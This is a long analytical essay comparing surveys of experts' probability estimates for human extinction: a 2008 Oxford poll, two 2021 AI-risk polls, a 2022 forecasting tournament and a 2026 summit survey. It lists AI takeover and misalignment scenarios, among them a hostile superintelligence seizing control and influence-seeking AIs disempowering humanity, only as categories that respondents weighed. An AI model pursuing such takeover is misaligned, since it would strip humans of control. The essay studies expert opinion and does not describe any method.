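The main reason to quote the poll is that the alternatives in 2008 were worse. Most other figures for the total risk each came from one person, such as Martin Rees's 50% for the survival of civilisation. The poll draws on several people, and Sandberg and Bostrom described how they collected the answers, warned about biases and plotted every response. Beard and colleagues add that biases are especially troublesome when people attach their names to a number, which the Oxford respondents did not have to do.

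The copy of Aird's database with the extra columns also gives each estimate of total risk a subjective weight for quality. The 2008 poll gets 10, the Metaculus forecast gets 3 and each individual's estimate gets 1. The poll's weight seems generous, because without the number of respondents or a measure of how much they influenced one another, nobody can tell how many independent opinions the median is equivalent to.

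The main argument against quoting the poll is that repetition makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers on existential risk often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist, and that this removes the incentive to produce better ones. Repetition also makes later polls less reliable, because a respondent who has seen 19% in several papers may give a similar answer. The agreement between the two polls will then look like confirmation.

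Rowe and Beard offer a way to settle some of the disagreement by distinguishing between using a probability to predict an event, to set priorities among risks, and to draw people's attention to a problem or coordinate their work on it. The last use requires the least accuracy. The 19% is accurate enough to show that some people who had thought about extinction took it seriously, but not for a cost-benefit calculation, where replacing 19% with 1% would cut the estimated benefit of prevention by a factor of 19.

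A fair quotation should give the year, the setting and the exact outcome, and say that the figure is a median of informal guesses. It should also say that the number of respondents is unknown and that blanks were omitted. Two sentences are enough: "In an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, the median guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The organisers did not state how many people answered, and they left out blanks, some of which may have meant zero." Bostrom's footnote includes most of this and adds a useful warning about representativeness, but it does not mention the unknown number of respondents or the omitted blanks.

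Anyone quoting the figure for one hazard also needs the wording of its row, because some rows count all deaths up to 2100 and others count only deaths in the single biggest event.

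## Two 2021 polls of AI-risk researchers and why they disagreed

In June 2021, two polls of people who study the dangers of AI came out a week apart. Four organisations were on both mailing lists and the questions covered much the same danger, but the median answer was 30% in one poll and 10% in the other. The estimates are dated, since people gave them before ChatGPT existed, but the disagreement is still worth studying. The organisers published far more detail than Sandberg and Bostrom had in 2008 and discussed the difference in public, so readers can check some of their explanations against the numbers.

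### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger writes in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) that his poll began with an argument on an internet forum, where he had criticised an analysis for giving some AI disasters too low a probability. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had represented at the 2008 conference. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left the AI company OpenAI. Contacts shared the questions at OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

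In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause in the first question was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". It came with a note to compare the real future with one in which civilisation makes a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. The cause in the second question was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which researchers call misalignment. Neither question specified a time frame, and respondents could write any number.

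The medians were 20% for too little research and 30% for misalignment, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions and another gave 98% and 96%. Some respondents gave very different answers for the two causes. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

### Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's poll

The other poll was older, although its results came out later. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a questionnaire that they sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom (56%) replied. They mainly wanted to know which kinds of AI disaster researchers found most likely, and their published summary doesn't give the overall risk. Sam Clarke supplied these figures during the online discussion of Bensinger's results:

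| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if effective altruists and like-minded people did no further work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

Many respondents presumably did such work themselves, so in the last row they were partly judging their own usefulness. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on the unpublished full paper.

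The form used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included disasters that AI causes directly, disasters that would not have happened without it, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

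### Which AI disaster, if one happens

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans end up extinct or powerless. In a third, AIs pursue whatever is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The last two were a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

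The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. These percentages are conditional, like Müller and Bostrom's 18%, but they assume that the catastrophe has already happened. Someone who put the overall risk at 10% and gave war a 12% share would think there was a 1.2% chance of an existential catastrophe through an AI-related war.

Hardly any respondents thought all five scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, yet at least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario. For "Superintelligence", the interquartile range was 5% to 20%, and answers differed from their mean by an average of 13 percentage points. In the most extreme split the organisers could describe, with six equal camps each certain of a different scenario, that average would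 have been about 28 points, so the actual disagreement was nearly half as large.

The results also show that adding the medians for separate scenarios doesn't necessarily give the median of their total. The medians for the three scenarios in which people lose control to AI sum to between 30% and 37.5%, but when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's own answers for the three, the median total was 50%.

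Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). More than two-thirds had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, which may only mean that they now thought something else would go wrong first.

Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. In the experiments on cars that won't start, people gave too little probability to causes that the list didn't name, so these respondents might have given the "other" scenarios more than 20% if they had seen a longer list. Respondents' jobs also seem to have made some difference. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and people in technical work about unsolved technical problems. The post's figures, read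 off graphs, are roughly 10% against 15%.

### Why the broader question should have scored higher

Both polls counted any existential catastrophe caused by misalignment, but Clarke's question also counted wars, misuse and wasted opportunities. As Clarke pointed out, anyone answering both consistently should therefore give his question at least as high a probability as Bensinger's question on misalignment. But the median answer was 10% for Clarke's question and 30% for Bensinger's, and the means were 23% and 40%.

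The scenario answers give a rough idea of the real gap. If each of Clarke's respondents attributed half of the risk to misalignment, their mean for misalignment alone would be about 12%. Half is only a typical share, and people who were more worried overall may have attributed a larger share to misalignment. Still, the mean for misalignment can't exceed 23%, the mean for all AI catastrophes together. On a like-for-like comparison, Bensinger's mean of 40% was therefore between 1.7 and 3.5 times as high.

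Clarke evidently expected the narrower questions to produce lower estimates. Before Bensinger released his data, Clarke predicted a median of 5% for both, half the overall median in his own poll. The actual medians were 20% and 30%.

Clarke's question may have been even broader than most respondents realised. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader gave the example of a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to count such cases and should have said so. One respondent remembered not knowing whether to include them. If such cases count, the question covers much of all existential risk, so a median of 10% looks even lower.

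### Who received the questions

One possible explanation is that the polls reached different people. Clarke's list left out OpenAI and DeepMind but included several groups that Bensinger had not approached, such as the Canadian AI institute Mila, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bensinger thought his own list had more AI researchers and fewer groups with other priorities.

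He gave the mean answers by organisation in replies to readers of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), a page where people could guess the results in advance:

| Affiliation given | Too little research (mean) | Misalignment (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 39% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 16% | 35% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 19% | 27% |
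| OpenAI | 13% | 21% |
| All who named an organisation other than MIRI (22 people) | 19% | 28% |

OpenAI's staff can't be the reason for Bensinger's high figures, because they gave the lowest means in the table. None of his respondents said they worked at DeepMind. Clarke's mean for AI catastrophes of every kind was 23%, and Bensinger's means for misalignment alone were higher than that at all four organisations that both polls approached. The extra organisations on Clarke's list could have brought his mean down to 23%, but only if their staff were much more optimistic. If, for example, half his respondents had averaged 33%, the other half would have had to average 13%. Clarke published no breakdown by organisation, so nobody outside his team can check this.

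The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's poll does not explain well why its results differed from Clarke's, because the polls still disagree when those staff are excluded. They were far more pessimistic than everyone else, but only five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked (19%) were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 (2%) in Clarke's poll.

Among the 22 people who named another organisation, the median for misalignment was 26%, still far above Clarke's 10%. Their mean was 28%, five points above his 23%, whereas the full groups' means were 17 points apart. The five-point gap could easily be due to chance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 28 points, a guess that fits such widely spread answers, chance differences in who replied would typically move the gap between groups of 22 and 75 by about seven points. For the full groups, the same calculation gives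 about five points, so the 17-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Even without chance differences, the two means should not have been equal, because Clarke had asked about a wider set of disasters.

Removing MIRI respondents lowers the median for the question on too little research to 10%, the same as Clarke's. The match is still surprising, because that question covers only the risk that a huge research effort could have removed, while Clarke's category is much wider.

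Comparing only people who named an employer also excludes the 17 who didn't, whose mean for misalignment was high, at about 45%. Removing only the five known MIRI staff lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Some of the 17 may also have worked at MIRI. If five or six of them did and shared their colleagues' views, that would explain the group's high mean, but everyone else would still average about 28%.

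The invitation list clearly affected the means, because a few people who answer 80% can raise a mean, and the organiser decides whether to invite them. The list explains less of the gap between the medians of 30% and 10%.

### A pessimist as organiser

Bensinger acknowledged that he might have influenced the answers. People knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some may have wanted to please him or at least not to seem complacent. Those who had followed the forum argument had also seen his prediction that most safety researchers would answer above 10%. He removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so at least some had answered knowing that he would see who they were.

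Aird, who had been adding both polls to his database of estimates, doubted that this could have such a large effect. The effect can't be measured, because no comparable group received the same two questions from a neutral organiser. The figures by organisation don't help either, since staff at OpenAI and CHAI knew just as well who was asking.

Another theory from the discussion was that people may give lower numbers in public because a high one makes them sound like a doomsday prophet. One person recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in Clarke's poll when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. The theory might explain why Bensinger's results were higher than most estimates people had published under their own names, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two polls, because both organisers published the answers without names. Aird made a similar point about the 2008 conference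 poll, which was also anonymous but had a median of only 5% for extinction through AI.

### Fourteen options below 10%

Bensinger's respondents typed in a probability, while Clarke's chose one from a list. The options were 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, then every whole percentage up to 10%, then every multiple of five up to 100%. Fourteen options were therefore below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger suspected that this made low answers seem normal. He had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%.

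Survey researchers have found effects of this kind. *Asking difficult questions* describes an experiment in which 133 people reported how often they did various things, choosing from a list of either high or low frequencies. People gave higher estimates when the list had higher values, apparently because they took its range as a guide to what was usual. The effect was larger for harder questions, so it could be large for the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is very hard to estimate. But the experiment was about people's own habits, and researchers who work with probabilities may be less easily swayed.

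Clarke's list of answer options does not easily explain the whole gap. It had 33 options, with 20% in the middle. Respondents who assumed that the middle option was a typical view would have moved towards 20% from either side, which can't lower a group's median from 30% to 10%. The order of the options might have had a larger effect, if people started reading at 0.0001% and stopped at the first number that seemed tolerable. Bensinger, however, leaned towards thinking that the order was not a big factor.

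Clarke used a list because he had been advised that people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to write the number themselves. A list with no small values would have forced anyone who thought the risk was one in ten thousand to round it up to 1% or down to zero. So a list that lets optimists answer accurately will probably have many low options, which may draw other people's answers down.

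### What counts as "drastically less"

The wording probably mattered at least as much as the answer format. Clarke suggested that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", though both organisers meant roughly the same thing. Some of his own respondents may have skipped the definition and assumed the term meant extinction.

Comments from Bensinger's respondents show how much an answer could change depending on how they interpreted a question. One person answered 50% for misalignment but thought the answer would be "more like 15%" on the most plausible narrow reading. The broad reading could also count futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since then no AI does what people want. Another gave 20% as a compromise between reading "drastically less" as a future far better than the present that could have been better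 still, and reading it as humanity destroying the world.

Bensinger deliberately set no threshold for how much of the future's potential had to be lost, but when readers asked for one, he said he would count the loss of a tenth as an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's definition requires that most of the potential be lost, with very little remaining. The difference is unimportant to someone who expects a misaligned AI to destroy nearly everything, but someone who expects people to keep a reduced share of the future could answer 5% on Ord's definition and 40% on Bensinger's.

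A reader on LessWrong wondered whether the people who gave the highest answers had misread the question as asking how bad things would be *if* AI turned out to be misaligned. Someone who knew at least one AI-risk researcher with an estimate that high replied that the answers were probably sincere.

Clarke later drew a lesson from his own form that applies to both polls. When a question uses a vague concept, respondents can interpret it differently without the organiser noticing, and the median then combines answers to different questions. He had tested the form in about ten calls in which people talked through their answers, but problems remained. He thought interviews might have worked better with so small a group.

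### Predictions made before the results

In the forum argument, Bensinger had quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. The closest question in his poll was the one on too little research. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these organisations, 11 (58%) answered above 10%. Of the 15 technical researchers in that group, 10 (67%) did. Bensinger called this "a far cry" from his prediction. He thought the field had changed since 2017 but also that he should have hedged more.

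His prediction was closer than he acknowledged. His notes on overlapping points in the chart show that two of the technical researchers, one at the Future of Humanity Institute and one at CHAI, answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have counted. People who are unsure tend to choose round numbers, so a prediction that sets its threshold at a round number can fail just because it excludes that number.

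Most of the readers who guessed the results on Bensinger's prediction page guessed too low. Aird expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the question on too little research, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. Another reader guessed each organisation's mean on both questions and was too low every time for the five organisations that had respondents. The largest error was on misalignment, where the reader guessed a mean of 8% for Open Philanthropy and the actual mean was about 35%.

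These people knew the field well but still misjudged what their colleagues thought. That matters for any poll of a small community, because unsure respondents may copy what they take to be the expert view. If they believe the usual answer is 8% when it is 35%, they will lower the median by deferring to an opinion that few people hold.

### An experiment that could have settled it

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and had commented on drafts of Bensinger's questions, reviewed both polls in an AI alignment newsletter two weeks after Bensinger published (Shah 2021, *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*). He called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and warned readers not to cite them as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". He saw the disagreement over scenarios in Clarke's poll as one more reason not to take the overall figures seriously.

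The comparison can't show how much each explanation contributed, because the two polls differed in wording, answer format, organiser and invitation list. They were also nine months apart, so some people may have changed their minds. The same problem affects comparisons with later polls, such as the 2026 summit survey, which used different wording again.

An organiser could have tested the wording or the answer list by giving two versions of the form to randomly chosen halves of one group. If that group had been as large as both polls combined, which collected 119 replies, each half would have had about 60 people. With answers as widely spread as those assumed above, chance would typically separate the two means by about five points. A 15-point effect from the answer list would very probably have shown up, but an effect of three or four points would not.

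## The 2022 forecasting tournament as a comparison

Around 2021, the economist Ezra Karger looked for existing estimates of extinction risk and found a few policy reports and a survey from a conference where people had "really quickly written down their forecasts" (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). That description fits the 2008 poll well. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted answers from people who would work on such questions for months, argue with those who disagreed, and write down their reasons.

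The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. It is the closest anyone has come to repeating the 2008 list with the kind of structured procedure that Beard and colleagues had recommended.

### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in Tetlock's earlier research, on questions such as who would win a foreign election within the next year or two. Most of the experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and some studied existential risk in general.

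Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, to compare reasons and revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone could revise again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own. Participants wrote more than five million words of argument during the tournament.

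Accuracy on questions about 2100 was difficult to reward because the answers would come too late for forecasters to collect a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters on questions with answers due in 2024 or 2030. They also gave cash prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful.

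For the long-run questions, participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. The idea is that if a well-informed group tends towards the truth, thinking hard about the truth is a good way to predict its answer. Karger and colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers could be checked. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and both did better than people paid for neither. But the tournament's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly.

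### The medians next to those of 2008

The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). For a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years (about 800 million people in 2022), the medians were 20% and 9%.

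| Extinction by 2100 | 2008 conference | 2022 experts | 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The later start explains little of the drop in the total. If the yearly risk is constant, 19% over the 92 years from 2008 is equivalent to about 16% over the 78 years from 2022. Differences in the hazards covered may explain more. Nanotechnology weapons tied as the top hazard in 2008, but Karger does not mention them among the tournament's main subjects.

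Differences in definitions and respondents also make the comparison loose. The 2022 organisers spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI catastrophe ran to about three pages, while the 2008 report gives none. Every Oxford participant could answer every question, but each 2022 expert figure for a single hazard comes only from specialists in that hazard, 29 for AI and 14 for nuclear war.

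The AI specialists' first answers, given before any discussion, are the closest match to the conditions of 2008. Their median was 6%, slightly above the Oxford figure of 5%. By the end it had fallen to 3%, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Persuasion is one possible cause, but Karger also mentions AI news during those months and doubts that the statistical test for the change means much. By then, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had also dropped out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially influenced the other's forecasts.

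The AI specialists also gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, four times their figure for extinction. In 2008, the median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction were both 5%. The 2022 specialists evidently took seriously the possibility that AI could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

The comparison is harder for pathogens. The superforecasters' median for extinction through an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, which is 1/200 of the 2% from 2008. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses the tournament's forecasts to model the dangers of advanced biotechnology. It estimates that the experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' answers do.

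Both groups put extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% that the Oxford respondents gave natural pandemics because, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out, the question explicitly excluded natural pathogens.

A comparison is possible for less deadly pandemics. Clancy reprints the final medians for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which in 2022 meant about 80 million people. This lies between the two death tolls on the 2008 form:

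| Pathogen | 2008: at least 1 million dead | 2008: at least 1 billion dead | 2022 experts: over 1% dead | 2022 superforecasters: over 1% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 10.25% | 4% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 8.14% | 3.62% |

The 2008 medians imply that the chance of 80 million deaths is between 10% and 30% for an engineered pathogen, and between 5% and 60% for a natural one. The experts' answers fall within both ranges, near the bottom. The superforecasters' answers fall below both, even though the superforecasters had just lived through COVID-19, which should have made a pandemic easy to imagine.

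### Who joined, and who left

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Nobody published such a count for the 2008 poll. The tournament's organisers had found experts partly through their own professional networks, and research assistants picked the participants from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample and says it was younger on average than most people's idea of an expert.

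The difference in meetup attendance probably explains some of the gap between 6% and 1%, because worry about extinction is one of the things that draws people to the movement. The attendance figures can't show how much it explains, because people may worry under the influence of those they meet there, or may attend because they had already studied the risks and found them alarming.

Superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three told Karger that they wouldn't because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Karger suspects that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, since they would rather reduce a risk than forecast it. If both effects are real, superforecasters and experts as a whole disagree even more than the participants did. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement suspected the opposite bias among the experts. Superforecasters are used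 to tournaments, but academics who devote that much time to one may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This may be because some people are pessimists by temperament and the field attracts them. Participants might also think that the world copes badly with shocks of any kind, or that AI will make biological and nuclear weapons more dangerous. Karger sees no way to distinguish these explanations using the data. The near-perfect agreement on asteroids and similar hazards counts against the simplest version of the temperament explanation, in which experts give higher estimates for every risk.

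Another result favours the lower figures. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues add that those most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Readers who guessed the results of Bensinger's 2021 poll had made the opposite mistake. Somebody who misjudges their colleagues may still be right about AI, so the result is only weak evidence for the lower figures.

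### The spread within each group

The gap between the medians is small compared with the disagreement inside each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out answers of zero. Most of the AI specialists' answers lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' answers clustered loosely around one in a thousand, except for one of one in a trillion.

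*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts the participants' answers of exactly zero on four extinction questions. These made up between 3% and 6% of the replies, and most came from superforecasters. The count helps in judging the 2008 poll, whose organisers feared that some blanks had meant zero. If a similar share of the Oxford participants had left blanks for that reason, correcting for them would have changed the medians only slightly. The comparison is rough, because the tournament's participants had months to decide whether they meant zero.

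A commenter on the announcement noticed that the statistical margins around the medians looked narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower. Those margins describe how much the median might have changed with different participants of the same kind. They don't measure how unsure anyone was, so they can be narrow even when individual answers vary enormously.

### The public's answers in two formats

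The organisers also surveyed 912 American-style "educated public" respondents, all college graduates, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 5%.

The figure for extinction through AI was 2%. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the team could have asked random people on the internet instead.

The organisers then surveyed the same sample again with a different form, which asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". It gave examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

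The new form changed both the unit and the examples, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone. When the team later removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should be used in a calculation as a measure of belief.

Examples of other risks can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised the guess to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer is about one in 50,000.

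By September 2024, the team had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter. The participants had also seen background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

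### Which group to believe

The argument for trusting the superforecasters is that they have a forecasting record and most of the experts don't. On this view, polls of researchers give high estimates because people who already think extinction is likely are the ones who study it, and the 2008 median of 19% reflects who was polled. But the superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next two years, usually with probabilities well above zero. Nobody has shown that their skill carries over to rare events many decades away, and a specialist may notice a change in technology before a generalist does.

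The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the short-term questions that have now been settled. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But as individuals, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports pooling forecasts, at least for questions of this kind.

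Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across that result and three test scores, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. This favors the experts on AI, the hazard on which the two groups disagree most. But all four results reflect the same rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

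The experts' faith in technology also led them to overestimate how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all participants, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

A follow-up project suggests why more evidence of this kind may not settle the argument soon. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical,

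 who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group put extinction through AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and they barely moved closer. Even the most informative question they could find with an answer due by 2030 would, on their own estimates, close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them.

Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing. When the organisers extended the deadline to 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in well-being, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. A low estimate for 2100 can therefore come from someone who expects the danger later. The 2008 form had only one deadline, so it could not have shown this either.

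Superforecasters have since changed their minds about timing. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a newer panel and uses a different definition. Its superforecasters expect AI to outperform most professionals in non-physical work by 2047, slightly earlier than the experts do, and to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, against the experts' 2030. These earlier dates don't show whether superforecasters now think extinction is more likely, since the sceptics in the follow-up project also expected powerful AI this century and still put the risk at one in a thousand.

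## The 2026 summit survey and the effect of polling at an event

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had months to work on their answers. In 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security went back to the quicker method of the Oxford conference and gave attendees a questionnaire. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the invitation-only summit for people who work on existential risk. Attendees filled in the form in February, before the summit began.

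### The answers

Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34.1%. The interquartile range was 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. More people answered in the twenties than in any other band, but nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean well above the median. (An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.)

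The inclusion of disempowerment could by itself explain why this median is higher than the 19% of 2008.

Unlike the 2008 form, this one included a question about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The organisers defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year given for a 50% chance of it was 2033, and the latest was 2045. Everyone in the group therefore thought there was at least a 50% chance that such AI would be possible 55 years before the deadline. A respondent who put the risk at only 5% presumably expected powerful AI to arrive, but thought people would survive it and keep control.

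Respondents who expected the technology sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences in expected dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The rest must come from other disagreements, including over what the question meant.

### What respondents counted as disempowerment

Besides the respondent who put extinction itself below 10%, others explained how they had read the question. One counted a future as disempowerment only if humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Deliberately handing control to a successor species that shares many human values would therefore not count, even if AIs then made all the decisions. Another respondent found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

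It is also unclear whether the term covers dictatorship. If a small group used AI to seize permanent power, nearly all humans would lose their influence over the future, but some humans would still be in charge. A respondent who gives a 12% chance to extinction or a takeover by AI itself, and a further 10% to such a dictatorship, could answer 12% or 22% depending on how they read the term. Many attendees took the dictatorship scenario seriously, so this ambiguity could have moved the median noticeably.

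Estimates of disempowerment and extinction can differ widely, as an exchange in the comments on the published results shows. One commenter put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimates of what would follow. The colleague expected a takeover to kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and gave it a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives a chance of extinction of about 9%, part of which would fall after 2100. The same person could therefore answer 35% or 9%, depending on whether the question was about disempowerment or extinction.

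### No figures for single hazards

Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the chance of extinction from each of eight hazards. The summit's organisers asked only for the total, so readers can't tell how much of the 25% comes from AI and how much from pandemics or nuclear war. Readers also can't compare the summit and Oxford respondents hazard by hazard, which would have been more informative than comparing the totals.

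Instead, the organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). Work on "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more of it. "Better futures", meaning work to improve the long-term future beyond ensuring humanity's survival, had a mean of +0.51. Work to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI had a mean of −0.14, slightly in favour of less.

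These scores show where respondents wanted more resources to go, not how they ranked the dangers. Someone might give a takeover by misaligned AI a 20% chance and an AI-backed dictatorship a 3% chance, but still want to move resources to the second because hardly anybody works on it. One respondent wrote that their answers focused on which problems were most neglected. A commenter pointed out that people may have understood the question differently. Some may have supported more work on everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something.

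The date by which respondents expected artificial general intelligence mattered more here than for the overall risk. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The second group may have thought that misaligned AI was less dangerous, that enough people were already working on it, or that there was more time to solve the problem.

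One advantage of leaving out the hazards was that the summit's respondents were less exposed to unpacking bias, provided that they estimated the total before they reached the questions about resources.

### Who was invited and what they had read

The organisers warn that their respondents were self-selected practitioners, many of whom had probably already concluded that the risks deserved their attention. They add that publishing only the answers people agreed to share is a source of bias.

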